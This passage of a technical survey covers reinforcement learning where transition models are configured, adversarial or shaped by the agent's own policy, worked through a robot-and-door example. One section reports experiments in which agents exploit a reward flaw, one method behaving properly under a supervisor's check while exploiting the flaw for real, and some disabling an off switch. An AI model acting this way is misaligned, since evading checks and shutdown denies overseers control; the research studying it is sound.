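
The local count assumes that each feature, such as a door, has one parameter. The global list must include every combination of feature settings because the weights in a mixture add up to 1. If the list contained only the models "all doors shut", "door 1 open" and "door 2 open", the weights on the two open-door models could add up to at most 1. Both doors could then be half open, but they could not both be fully open.

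For a door, the local gradient also takes little computation, since it depends on a few probabilities and values. A feature such as engine boost affects every state in which the car is moving fast, so the local method has to add up its effects on all of them. With a global parameterisation, the method compares each complete model with the current mixture, which is simpler if there are only a few models.

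A local parameterisation makes the problem shorter to write down but no easier to solve, because an exhaustive search still has to solve one MDP for every combination of features.

### What current solvers manage

An exact solver for a parametric MDP would need a separate formula for every region of the parameter space in which a different policy is best. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu et al., 2026) tests two approaches that avoid this by solving the model at selected parameter settings. The tests covered 2,997 parametric problems, of which 1,249 were MDPs and the rest Markov chains.

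The tool PACPMA picks settings at random and fits a polynomial to the results. It reports a margin of error that holds, with a chosen level of confidence, for all but a small fraction of settings. DIRECT, an older general-purpose method, divides the parameter space into boxes and evaluates the centre of each. It then cuts some of the boxes into thirds, favouring those that are large or have good values. It doesn't use gradients, so flat regions don't stop it. With one door, it would try θ = 0.5 first, where the robot already pushes.

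Each run had ten minutes and 15 gigabytes of memory on a desktop computer.

| Method | Completed | Out of time | Out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACPMA | 1,979 | 191 | 827 |
| DIRECT, best of eight variants | 1,516 | 654 | 827 |
| DIRECT, standard | 1,380 | 790 | 827 |

PACPMA completed about two thirds of the problems. It fitted a constant (a polynomial of degree zero) in each, so this count doesn't measure how often it could fit a more detailed function. On the 1,339 problems that both PACPMA and standard DIRECT completed, DIRECT found a better value in 1,127 and a worse one in 59, though most of the differences were smaller than PACPMA's margin of error.

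Neither method guarantees finding the best setting without further assumptions. PACPMA's margin may not hold for a small fraction of settings, and Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the best setting could be among them. For example, if a plan needs ten doors to each be open to at least 0.3, only about 3 per cent of settings qualify, and a guarantee that covers 95 per cent of settings might not include any of them.

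If the steepest slope of the value is known, the best value DIRECT has found is below the optimum by at most that slope times the largest distance from a box's centre to its corner. For the robot's door, one cut into thirds gives a bound of 6.6 × 1/6 = 1.1, while the best value found is 0.18 below the optimum. With 25 doors, cutting every side into thirds once would create about 847 billion boxes.

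*Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) covers models with random waiting times and the problem of finding which parameter settings meet a requirement, rather than which setting is best. Its method also divides the parameter space into boxes, and it ran out of time on almost all the test problems. In one problem, it had classified 99.3 per cent of the space when time ran out. The remainder lay near the boundary between settings that meet the requirement and settings that don't, where each new box takes as much work as a large one but classifies a much smaller area.

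## When another party changes the transition model for its own ends

Suppose a building manager wants the door in the robot's grid open to let air through, but wants the robot to stay out of the doorway. The manager chooses the transition model, as the configurator does in a Conf-MDP, but doesn't care how quickly the robot finishes its errand. The manager also isn't trying to slow the robot down, as the imagined opponent in a robust MDP would.

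### Two reward functions

*Learning in Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Ramponi, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) introduced the non-cooperative Conf-MDP for such cases. It has the same states, actions and set of transition models as a Conf-MDP, but separate reward functions for the configurator and the agent. In the paper's version of the supermarket example, the owner arranges the shelves to raise profits, while the customers want to buy a few things and leave.

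The configurator moves first and commits to a model P. The agent then follows a policy π_P that is best for its own reward under P. Economists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. If J_c and J_o are the expected returns of the configurator and the agent, the configurator's problem is

max over P in 𝒫 of J_c(π_P, P), where π_P maximises J_o(π, P).

If the agent and the configurator have the same reward, the problem is an ordinary, cooperative Conf-MDP. If their rewards are opposed, the configurator picks the model that is worst for the agent, and Ramponi and colleagues note that the agent then responds with a robust policy.

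This last equivalence depends on the order of moves. In a robust MDP the agent commits to a policy first, whereas here it sees the configuration before it acts. The order makes no difference for sets that are rectangular by state-action pair, but it can for other sets. In the earlier example where one of two actions leads to the good state, an agent that knows the model obtains 4.74, twice what a memoryless policy can guarantee if the agent commits first.

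### A door the robot should leave alone

Let the manager's payoff be θ if the robot goes round and 0 if it pushes at the door. The two routes are equally good for the robot at an opening of about 0.299, written θ*. The table compares this manager with two others who have the same powers.

| What the manager wants | Choice of θ | Robot's reply | Robot's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a short errand | 1 | push | −1 |
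| a long errand | anything up to θ* | go round | −2.71 |
| the door open but unused | θ* | go round | −2.71 |

The third manager isn't hostile, but the robot does no better than with the second, because the manager stops opening the door just before the robot would start to benefit.

At θ* the robot is indifferent, so the result depends on how it breaks the tie. If it goes round, the manager chooses θ* and gets 0.299. Game theorists call this a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. If the robot pushes, the manager gets nothing at θ* and has to stay below it. There is then no best choice, because for every opening below θ* a slightly larger one is better. A best choice always exists if the door has a finite list of settings, as in the model of Ramponi and colleagues. With settings in hundredths, the manager chooses 0.29 however the robot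 breaks ties.

Ties matter much less when the two parties share a reward, because two policies that are equally good for the robot are then equally good for the configurator. With different rewards, a tiny change in θ or a small mistake about the robot can eliminate the manager's payoff. If the robot's discount factor were 0.8 instead of 0.9, it would start pushing at an opening of 0.262, and a manager who had chosen 0.29 would get nothing.

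### Learning how the agent will react

Ramponi and colleagues assume that the configurator knows its own reward and all M transition models but not the agent's reward, just as a shop owner rarely knows exactly what customers want. In each of K episodes of H steps, the configurator picks a configuration and observes the agent's best response. Its regret is the total return it loses by not using the best configuration from the start.

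One could treat the configurations as slot machines and use UCB1, a standard algorithm for choosing among them. UCB1 scores each configuration by its average return so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the highest score. After k episodes, a configuration tried N times has a bonus of

H √(2 log k / N).

A configuration's bonus grows slowly while it goes untried, so UCB1 keeps trying it again. If H = 10 and a configuration is worse than the best by 1, its bonus falls below this gap only after about 200 log k trials, which is roughly 1,840 of the first 10,000 episodes and 2,760 of the first million. The total regret therefore grows without limit, but only logarithmically.

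UCB1 needs this many trials because it looks only at total returns, and a poor return may be bad luck. The first algorithm of Ramponi and colleagues, Action-feedback Optimistic Configuration Learning (AfOCL), also uses the agent's actions. Since the configurator knows the transition models, it can calculate its expected return as soon as it knows what the agent does. AfOCL works as follows:

1. For every configuration, state and step, start with all actions as plausible.
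2. When the agent first acts in a state at a given step, keep only the action it took.
3. Calculate the configurator's value for each configuration, assuming that the agent always takes the plausible action that suits the configurator best.
4. Choose the configuration with the highest value, using UCB1's score instead where that is lower.

With the door's 101 settings, AfOCL would first try θ = 1, optimistically assuming that the robot goes round. This example slightly extends the original model by letting the manager's payoff depend on the setting as well as the state. If the robot pushes, AfOCL rules out that setting for good and tries 0.99. After 71 failures it reaches 0.29, where the robot goes round, and stays there. Each failure loses the 0.29 that the best setting would have earned, so the total regret is 20.6, however many errands follow.

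Ramponi and colleagues prove that AfOCL's regret is at most of the order of M H³ S² ρ, where S is the number of states and ρ is 1 if the agent's policy is deterministic and at most SH otherwise. Even if the policy is stochastic, AfOCL records only the first observed action. This works if the agent breaks ties in the configurator's favour, because all the actions it randomises between must then be equally good for the configurator.

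AfOCL learns about each configuration separately. The second algorithm, Reward-feedback Optimistic Configuration Learning (RfOCL), also receives noisy observations of the agent's reward. That reward is the same in every configuration, so observations from one help to predict the agent's behaviour in all the others. RfOCL keeps a range for the reward of each state and uses it to derive a range for the value of each action. It discards an action if the action's highest possible value is below another action's lowest. Once it has learned that every move gives the robot a reward of −1, it can calculate that the robot will push at 0.30 and above, so it needn't try those settings.

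RfOCL has a regret bound that doesn't depend on the number of configurations, provided the agent has some chance of visiting every state in every configuration. But the bound grows roughly with the inverse square of the smallest difference between the agent's best and second-best actions. At θ = 0.30 this difference is 0.0073, which gives a factor of about 19,000. A configurator that wants to push the agent to its point of indifference therefore wants the settings where the agent's reply is hardest to predict from its rewards.

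### Obstacles, exercises and shelves

The main test has the same structure as the manager's door. An agent crosses a three-by-three grid from the middle of one side to the middle of the other, and the configurator earns 1 for every step the agent spends in the central cell. An obstacle there blocks the agent's move towards the exit with probability p, which the configurator sets. The agent can also leave the centre sideways and reach the exit in three moves. If we ignore the time limit and the agent's occasional slips, pushing past the obstacle takes 1/(1−p) moves on average, so the agent keeps pushing as long as p is no more than 2/3. The configurator therefore earns most by setting p to about 2/3, since a weaker obstacle lets the agent through sooner and a stronger one makes it walk around.

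Ramponi and colleagues ran this test with 10 configurations for 2,000 episodes and with 30 for 4,000. Averaged over 50 runs, the regret of AfOCL and RfOCL levelled off, while UCB1's kept growing. RfOCL stopped choosing bad configurations within 500 episodes in both cases. In further tests with a deterministic agent and up to 200 configurations, AfOCL's regret had not levelled off after 5,000 episodes in the largest case, but RfOCL's had.

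These results are much better than the theory guarantees. With 10 configurations, 10 steps and 9 states, M H³ S² is 810,000 even for a deterministic agent. The configurator earns at most 10 per episode, so no algorithm can lose more than 20,000 in 2,000 episodes.

In a second test, a teacher chooses how exercises follow one another. The teacher wants hard exercises and the student wants easy ones, and if the student refuses an exercise, both lose 1 unit of reward. With 40, 60 and 100 configurations, RfOCL and AfOCL both had much lower regret than UCB1, and RfOCL's advantage over AfOCL grew with the number of configurations. In a test on a small supermarket with ten shelf layouts, RfOCL and AfOCL performed about equally well, and RfOCL's regret had nearly levelled off after 20,000 episodes.

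All these tests assume that the agent plays a best response from its first episode in a new configuration. Real customers need time to learn a new layout, so an algorithm that permanently records their first action would store misleading data. Ramponi and colleagues acknowledge that changing an environment usually costs more than learning a policy, but they leave out this configuration cost, which would matter to a shop that tried 71 bad layouts.

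### Environment design by planning

If the configurator knows how the agent will respond, it has nothing to learn and only has to search. Zhang, Chen and Parkes described this problem in 2009 as "environment design". Ramponi and colleagues explain that an "interested party" changes an environment to influence an agent, and knows how the agent will respond to every possible change. The environment doesn't have to be an MDP.

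*Equi-Reward Utility Maximizing Design in Stochastic Environments*, by Keren and colleagues, covers the special case in which the environment is an MDP and both parties want the agent to do well, and it accounts for the cost of modifications. A designer who may open at most three of ten doors, for example, has 176 possible environments to search.

A shared reward makes this search easier. If the robot can ignore an open door, opening more doors never makes it worse off, so its value with all the remaining doors open is an upper limit on what it can achieve with only some of them open. If that limit is below the best design found so far, the search can skip all those choices. The limit doesn't hold for the manager who wants the door unused, because that manager's payoff drops from 0.299 to zero when the door opens slightly too far.

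### Leaders, followers and gradients

Recent work treats the leader's choice as a continuous setting x and improves it by following a gradient. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, also allow for many followers and for events outside the leader's control. The leader picks x, chance picks a context ξ, and together they determine the transition model, the rewards and the starting state of an MDP. A follower solves that MDP, and the leader tries to minimise

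F(x) = average over ξ of f(x, π_(x,ξ), ξ),

where π_(x,ξ) is the follower's policy and f is the leader's loss.

In one example, a government sets taxes to maximise social welfare. A household's state is its wealth, its actions are how much to work and consume, and the context is its productivity and tastes. Income tax alters the transition model because it changes how wealth grows from one step to the next. Value-added tax changes the reward from consumption.

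Thoma and colleagues avoid ties by giving followers a bonus for randomness, with weight λ. The follower then has a unique best policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/λ), so its behaviour changes smoothly near a point of indifference instead of jumping. Suppose the robot at the door chooses once between its two plans with probabilities of this form. With λ = 0.1, the manager's best opening is about 0.26, where the robot still goes round 95 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.01, it is about 0.29. When a follower sometimes makes small mistakes, the manager therefore does best to keep the opening some distance from the point where the follower is indifferent.

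The smooth response also gives the leader a usable gradient. When x changes, the logarithm of an action's probability changes by 1/λ times the change in its Q-value relative to the policy's average. The Hyper Policy Gradient Descent algorithm estimates the leader's gradient from the followers' observed behaviour, so the leader doesn't need to know how the followers learn. The leader needs on the order of 1/δ⁴ updates to bring the gradient's size down to δ, compared with 1/δ² for methods that compute the gradient exactly.

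As with P-ITERATION, the result may be only a local optimum. In tests on tax design and on rewards a principal offers to agents, Thoma and colleagues found that their algorithm needed fewer leader updates than the benchmarks. They also found that the noise in its estimates sometimes helped it escape poor local solutions.

These methods let another party configure the transition model, whereas in the work of Lu and colleagues the agent itself takes the model-changing actions. A leader can also change the rewards instead of the transition probabilities. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies a leader who makes side payments to several independent followers for taking particular actions in particular states. For example, the manager could open the door fully and still get the robot to take the long way by offering a payment worth at least 1.71 to the robot at the start of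 the errand.

But if the manager paid a little more than 1.71 for every move to the right from A, the robot would do best to shuttle between A and B, collecting the payment each time.

### When the transition model changes from episode to episode

So far the agent has known the configuration before acting. The problem is harder when an opponent can change the transition probabilities in every episode without telling the agent. In the standard version, the opponent knows the agent's algorithm and fixes the sequence of models P₁, …, P_K and losses in advance. The agent picks a policy for each episode and afterwards sees only the states it visited and the losses it incurred there.

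No learner can do well in absolute terms if every model in the sequence is bad. Researchers therefore compare its total loss with that of the best fixed policy in hindsight:

Regret = Σ_k loss(π_k, P_k) − min over π of Σ_k loss(π, P_k).

Suppose the robot runs 1,000 errands, and the door is fully open on 700 of them and locked on the rest. A policy may depend on the step as well as the state, so "push once, then go round" is a fixed policy. Its value is −1 when the door is open and −3.44 when it is locked, for a total of −1,732. A robot that always goes round gets −2,710, so its regret relative to that policy is 978. A robot that knew the door's state each morning would get −1,513, but regret here isn't measured against that total. *Non-stationary* learning, a neighbouring field, uses the harder benchmark of the best sequence of policies.

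If the transition model stays fixed and only the losses change, learners can keep the regret over K episodes to the order of √K, so the average regret per episode goes to zero as K grows. Achieving this is far harder when the transition model changes, for two reasons.

Low regret may be computationally hard to achieve when an adversary chooses the transition probabilities. Abbasi Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues (2013) showed in *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* that an efficient algorithm with low regret would solve learning parity with noise. In that problem, the solver sees random bit strings and is told, with occasional errors, whether each has an odd or even number of ones in certain hidden positions, and must find those positions. Cryptographers have built encryption schemes on the assumption that this is hard.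 The 2013 result holds even if the learner sees the full transition model and all the losses after each episode.

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) derives a similar result for a game with two states and two actions per player. If a fixed but unknown opponent's actions may depend on the past, learning the best response is as hard as learning parity with noise. If they depend only on the current state, the opponent is part of an ordinary MDP, for which efficient methods exist.

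The other reason is a lack of information, which more computing power cannot make up for. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) constructed a problem that resembles a combination lock. Each of H steps has two states, one on the route to the reward and one off it, and a coin toss in every episode decides which is which. A wrong action takes the learner off the route for the rest of the episode, but the states it sees look equally random whether it is on the route or off it. Only the reward at the end reveals whether all H actions were right. Yet one fixed policy, determined by a hidden string of H bits, succeeds in every episode.

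The learner can do little better than try combinations. Tian and colleagues prove that over K episodes of H steps, its regret is at least on the order of min(√(2^H K), K). With 20 steps there are about a million combinations, so the average regret may not fall noticeably in the first several hundred thousand episodes. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) shows that the problem remains intractable even if the learner sees its opponent's actions. Regret on the order of √K is possible if the learner sees the opponent's whole policy after each episode and either side has a small enough set of policies to consider.

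### Easier benchmarks and slower change

One way around these results is to use a weaker benchmark. Tian and colleagues also compare the learner with the minimax value, the most it could guarantee against any opponent if it knew the game. Against this benchmark, their algorithm has regret of the order of K^(2/3), so average regret per episode halves when the number of episodes grows eightfold. In the door example, the minimax value is −2.71 per errand. The robot that always goes round therefore has no regret by this measure, although the door was open on 700 of its 1,000 errands. Critics object to the same caution in robust planning.

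Another way is to assume that the past soon stops mattering. In an early version of the 2013 paper, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Szepesvári (2013) consider one long run in which, under every policy and every model the opponent may use, the effect of the starting state fades by a factor of e^(−1/τ) per step. Over T steps, the regret against a list of N policies is then at most

(4 + 2τ²) √(T log N) + log N.

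With τ = 5, a thousand policies and a million steps, this comes to about 0.14 per step, where the largest possible loss is 1. It depends on the number of policies only through the logarithm, but the algorithm has to keep a weight for each policy. A grid with 40 cells and four actions has about 10²⁴ deterministic policies, so the method is practical only for a short list of policies.

A third approach measures how much the transition models change. Jin, Rouyer and colleagues (2023), in *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions*, define

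C = min over P' of Σ_k Σ_h max_(s,a) ‖P_k(·|s,a) − P'(·|s,a)‖₁,

where h runs over the steps of an episode, the maximum covers the states possible at that step, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. C is zero if the model never changes. Their algorithm has regret of the order of √K + C, leaving aside logarithms and the size of the problem, and the losses may change arbitrarily.

The algorithm adapts the confidence sets used by optimistic learners such as UCRL2, widening each set by an amount proportional to C divided by the number of observations. This is needed because if someone interfered with ten of a robot's 100 pushes at a door, that alone may put the observed success rate off by 0.1. The algorithm also gives the learner a bonus for visiting states it would otherwise rarely reach, because a small change in the model can badly distort the learner's estimates there. Jin and colleagues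 first assume that the learner knows C, then show how to remove this assumption.

Suppose a door is normally open but stays locked in 100 of 10,000 episodes, each with ten steps. Locking it changes the probabilities for pushing by a total of 2 at every step, so C is 2,000, while √K is 100. If the door is locked in half of the episodes, C is 100,000. That is also the largest possible regret when each step can add at most 1, so the guarantee doesn't limit regret any further.

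Earlier work on corrupted data compares the learner with the best policy for an uncorrupted MDP, so regret must grow with the changes to the losses as well. Jin and colleagues avoid this extra term by comparing the learner with the best policy for the MDPs that actually occurred.

### A few unreliable steps

An opponent who can change even one step in every episode can make C grow in proportion to K. In *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026) therefore count the unreliable steps instead of measuring the size of the changes. The opponent completely controls Λ known steps of each episode, and the other steps follow a fixed but unknown model. One of their examples is a network with one vulnerable router.

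In this method, the learner tracks how its policy would behave after each possible outcome of the unreliable steps. This behaviour depends only on the reliable steps, so it is the same in all episodes. The opponent affects only the probability of each outcome, which the learner can treat as part of a changing loss.

Schlisselberg and colleagues use two benchmarks: the best policy that depends only on the current state and step, and the best policy that may also remember the episode so far. Memory can help only when the transition model changes. For example, a junction's left passage might be open in half of the episodes and its right passage in the other half. If an earlier step of each episode reveals which passage is open, a policy with memory can always choose correctly, while one that depends only on the current state and step fails half the time.

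If the unreliable steps are consecutive, the regret is at most on the order of H√(K(SA)^(Λ+1)) against policies with memory and H√(K S³ A^(Λ+1)) against policies without memory. Each bound is informative only once it falls below HK, the largest possible loss. The table shows how many episodes this takes with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Unreliable steps Λ | Benchmark with memory | Benchmark without memory |
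|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| 2 | 64,000 | 64,000 |
| 3 | 2.6 million | 256,000 |
| 19 (all) | about 10³² | about 10¹⁵ |

A guarantee against policies with memory also applies to policies without memory, so the second bound is useful only when there are three or more unreliable steps. The number of episodes grows exponentially with the number of unreliable steps, but not with the length of the episode.

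The last row is the fully adversarial problem. *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proved that the average regret can go to zero even in this case. Schlisselberg and colleagues give the paper's regret bound as √((SA)^H K), which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. The bound becomes informative only after a number of episodes that is exponential in H, so it doesn't contradict the combination lock example.

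If the learner doesn't know which steps are unreliable, Schlisselberg and colleagues can still guarantee low regret, but it grows as K^(2/3) instead of √K.

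## Transition probabilities that depend on the agent's own policy

If a robot goes through a door very often, the people who work nearby may start to keep the door shut. The transition probabilities then change because of the robot's policy, so comparing two policies requires evaluating each one under the transition probabilities it produces. The robot hasn't taken a model-changing action, and the people aren't steering it towards a goal of their own, as a leader in a leader-follower game would.

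### When the agent doesn't take the action it chose

In the simplest case the world stays the same, but something comes between the agent's choice and its action. A supervisor may override a dangerous command, or a damaged motor may fail to execute it. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, describe such cases with a modified-action MDP. It adds to an ordinary MDP a function P_A(a|π,s), the probability that an agent with policy π ends up taking action a in state s. The probability of moving from s to s' is then

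P_π(s'|s) = Σ_a P_A(a|π,s) P(s'|s,a).

In an ordinary MDP, P_A(a|π,s) is π(a|s). In a modified-action MDP, it may depend on the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it never reaches. For example, a supervisor could inspect the policy and block the agent in every state because the policy contains one bad choice.

Suppose the door in the robot's grid is fully open, but a safety system replaces "down" in A with "stay" 80 per cent of the time. A robot that keeps choosing "down" gets through with probability 0.2 at each step, as if the door were open to 0.2. Continuing to choose "down" is worth −3.57 and going round is worth −2.71, so the robot would do better to go round.

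Whether a learning robot finds this out depends on how it learns. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for every action in every state. After a step from s to s' with reward r, it moves the estimate for the action taken towards

r + γ max_a' Q(s',a').

Langlois and Everitt assume that the learner records the action it actually took. The estimate for "down" then changes only when the robot does move down, and it settles at −1. The robot keeps choosing "down" and getting −3.57. More generally, they proved that Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the unmodified MDP, as long as the agent keeps taking every action in every state. A safety system that blocked "down" every time would break this condition.

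Sarsa, another standard method, replaces the maximum with the value of the agent's next action. In a modified-action MDP, the action drawn from the policy can differ from the action the agent actually takes, so it matters which one Sarsa uses. "Virtual Sarsa" uses the first, and "Empirical Sarsa" uses the second. Evolution strategies instead try out variations of a whole policy and keep those that earn more reward.

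| Method | Takes the modification into account? |
|---|---|
| Q-learning | no |
| Virtual Sarsa | no |
| Empirical Sarsa | only for later steps |
| Evolution strategies | yes |

In A, Empirical Sarsa makes the same mistake as Q-learning. In B, where the routes through A and C are equally short, Q-learning is indifferent, but Empirical Sarsa goes through C because it has learned that robots in A tend to get stuck there.

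Empirical Sarsa converges only if some policy is best according to its own estimates, and such a policy may not exist. In a counterexample by Langlois and Everitt, the environment replaces action 3 with the worse action 2 only if the policy always chooses 3. Action 3 therefore looks best only until the agent always chooses it.

Other researchers had suggested that the difference was between on-policy methods, which learn about the policy they are following, and off-policy methods, which can learn about a different policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but still ignores the modification.

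### Supervisors, off switches and whisky

Langlois and Everitt tested the four methods on a task that the agent could do either in simulation or for real. The reward had a flaw that let the agent earn an extra point without doing the task properly. Before the agent acted for real, a supervisor checked its policy in simulation and stopped the run if the policy would exploit the flaw there.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose the real task and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation instead. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved properly under the check and exploited the flaw in the real task. Each method behaved the same way in all 100 of its runs. Without discounting, the published rewards imply averages of −2.6 for the first two methods, 0.6 for Empirical Sarsa and 2.7 for evolution strategies, compared with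 1.8 for doing the task properly throughout. Langlois and Everitt argue that the methods with the lowest reward may be the most desirable here, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

But ignoring modifications is not always desirable. In one further test, the agent could disable an off switch. In another, it could drink whisky that earned a small reward but made its later actions erratic. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two methods disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

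A designer can get the better behaviour in both tests by deciding what the learner records. If it records the action it chose instead of the one it took, the effects of the whisky become part of the transition probabilities, and Q-learning learns to avoid them. This requires the modification to depend only on the state and the chosen action. It would not work for the supervisor who checks the policy in simulation, because in that case the outcome of the real task depends on choices in other states.

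### Stable and optimal policies

In other cases the environment responds to the agent's policy. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of self-driving cars. If a single car drives carefully for a day, other drivers don't notice and the car has fewer accidents. If a whole fleet always drives carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in, and the fleet's journeys take longer.

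Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, assign to every policy π the transition model P_π and the reward function r_π that result from deploying it. The name comes from "performative prediction", the study of predictions that change what they predict. Let V(π,π') be the value of following policy π in the world that responds to π'. There are two natural goals:

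- A policy π is performatively optimal if it maximises V(π,π), its value in the world it brings about.
- A policy π is performatively stable if no other policy π' has a higher V(π',π), so that the agent has no reason to change once the world has responded.

The door shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the robot picks a route at the start of each errand and uses the door on a share x of them. The more it uses the door, the more people close it, so that θ = 1 − x. The average value of an errand is then

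−x/(1 − 0.9x) − 2.71(1 − x).

| Policy | Share x through the door | Opening θ | Value of the door route | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always go round | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2.71 |
| Optimal | 0.44 | 0.56 | −1.65 | −2.25 |
| Stable | 0.70 | 0.30 | −2.71 | −2.71 |
| Always use the door | 1 | 0 | −10 | −10 |

Under the optimal policy, the door is still a better route than going round, so a robot that treated the transition probabilities as fixed would use the door more. It would have no reason to stop increasing its use until the door was no better than going round, which would eliminate the door's entire benefit.

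Bell and colleagues call a policy "ratifiable", a term from philosophy, if it only takes actions that are best given the policy itself. This is essentially the same condition as stability. They proved that if a learner based on action values settles on a policy, and its estimates become accurate, that policy must be ratifiable. Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which someone who can predict the agent's policy decides how much to put in an opaque box. Taking only that box earns 10 if the predictor expects this and 0 otherwise. Also taking a second, transparent box always adds 5. Always taking one box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5, but only the second policy is ratifiable.

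A ratifiable policy exists whenever the transition probabilities depend continuously on the policy, but a learner may never settle on it. The robot's only ratifiable policy uses the door on 70 per cent of errands. A common kind of learner takes the action that currently looks best, apart from rare experiments, so it can't maintain this mixture and keeps switching between the routes.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* takes a different approach to problems like Newcomb's.

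This 2026 paper implements an agent that, for very small problems, compares whole policies by their lowest expected reward over a set of models instead of learning a value for each action.

### When repeated retraining converges

A designer often deploys a policy, waits for the world to respond, trains a new policy on the result, and repeats. If this process converges, it produces a stable policy, but it may not converge. For example, a robot that always goes round finds the door fully open, so after retraining it always uses the door. People then shut the door, and after the next retraining the robot goes round again.

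The cycle arises because the best policy can jump when the world changes only slightly. Mandal and colleagues therefore add a penalty that makes the best policy change gradually. They describe a policy by d(s,a), the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s, and at each round they maximise

Σ d(s,a) r(s,a) − (λ/2) Σ d(s,a)²,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty favours policies that spread their visits over many states and actions.

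A simple version for the door subtracts a penalty of (λ/2)(x² + (1−x)²) from the value of an errand. With λ = 2, a robot that starts by going round still alternates forever between never using the door and using it on 93 per cent of errands. With λ = 4, it settles at 58 per cent. Its average value without the penalty is then −2.35, better than the stable policy's −2.71. The improvement is a coincidence, because the penalty pulls the robot towards an even split and the optimal share happens to be close to one half.

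The general result requires the world to respond smoothly. If d changes by some distance, the rewards may change by at most ε_r times that distance and the transition probabilities by at most ε_p times it. With S states, retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

λ > 12 S^(3/2) (2ε_r + 5Sε_p) / (1−γ)⁴.

The remaining distance then shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. But the condition requires a very large λ. With four states, γ = 0.9, fixed rewards and ε_p = 0.01, λ must exceed 192,000, although no policy can earn a discounted return above 10 if rewards are at most 1. An agent with such a penalty would in effect ignore the reward and spread its visits as evenly as it could.

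Much weaker penalties were enough for convergence in the experiments, where an agent moved across a grid and other agents, with their own views of the map, could override its moves. With λ = 1, retraining failed to converge only when the other agents reacted very abruptly to small changes in the first agent's policy. When they reacted more gently, retraining converged if λ was large enough, and converged faster as λ grew. When the first agent had to estimate the changed environment from sampled runs, more runs brought it closer to the stable solution.

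Mandal and colleagues also bound how much worse the resulting policy can be than the optimal one. The gap goes to zero as ε_r and ε_p do, so aiming for stability loses little if the policy barely affects the rewards and transition probabilities.

The environment may also take time to respond to a policy. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024), the new environment depends on the previous one as well as on the deployed policy. One method in the paper deploys the same policy several times before retraining, so that the data come from an environment that has had time to adjust.

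### Aiming for the optimal policy

To find the optimal policy, the agent has to account for how its policy changes the transition probabilities. At x = 0.5, the value of the door route is 0.89 higher than that of going round, so an ordinary policy gradient would increase x. But using the door more also makes people close it, which lowers the value at a rate of 1.49. The full slope is 0.89 − 1.49 = −0.60, so the robot should use the door less.

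Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, proved a version of the policy gradient theorem for this setting and based an algorithm on it. By the chain rule, the full gradient contains the ordinary policy term, the transition-model term that Metelli and colleagues derived for a configurator, and a term for any change in the rewards. In a Conf-MDP one can adjust the policy and the model separately, whereas here every change to the policy also changes the model.

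An agent that doesn't know how the world will respond to its policy can estimate the gradient of the policy's value by experiment. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, deploy pairs of slightly different policies and compare the results, which include the world's response. Their algorithm then moves part of the way towards the policy that scores highest under the estimated gradient. They gave the first proof that an algorithm can reach a performatively optimal policy in polynomial time.

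Following a gradient normally leads only to a local optimum. Chen and Huang rule this out by adding a bonus for randomness in the policy that is large relative to how strongly the world responds to the policy. They also assume that the world responds smoothly and that every policy visits every state often enough. The policy they find maximizes the reward plus the bonus. If the world responds strongly, the bonus must be large, and this policy may differ greatly from the one that maximizes the reward alone.

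### Averaging over several policies

Smooth responses are hard to guarantee, especially if the world contains other learners. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore drops the smoothness assumption and lets the agent draw a policy at random for each episode, with the world responding to the policy drawn. This mixture of policies is globally stable if no single policy would have earned more on average in the worlds that the drawn policies produced.

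In performative prediction, learners can always get arbitrarily close to a stable mixture. Mandal shows that this fails when the transition probabilities respond to the agent's policy. In a simple case of the counterexample, an agent must survive two steps, choosing action 1 or 2 at each. Only action 1 is safe in world A, and only action 2 is safe in world B. The agent always faces the world in which its deployed policy does worse, so its probability of survival is at most ¼. But always choosing action 1 guarantees survival in world A, and always choosing action 2 guarantees it in world B. For any mix of the two worlds, at least one of these policies therefore gives a survival probability of at least ½, so the agent always has a reason to deviate.

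Local stability is a weaker goal that can always be achieved. It weights the gains from deviating by how often the deployed policy visits each state. In the two-step example, suppose both worlds are equally common and the agent chooses at random. Switching to action 1 at only one step leaves the average survival rate at ¼, while switching at both raises it to ½. Local stability misses this improvement, as a gradient search would, because neither switch helps without the other.

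Mandal's algorithm for local stability raises the probability of each action according to the exponential of its value, weighted by visits to the state. After T deployments, the largest possible local gain is at most

√(S ln A / (2T)) / (1−γ)²,

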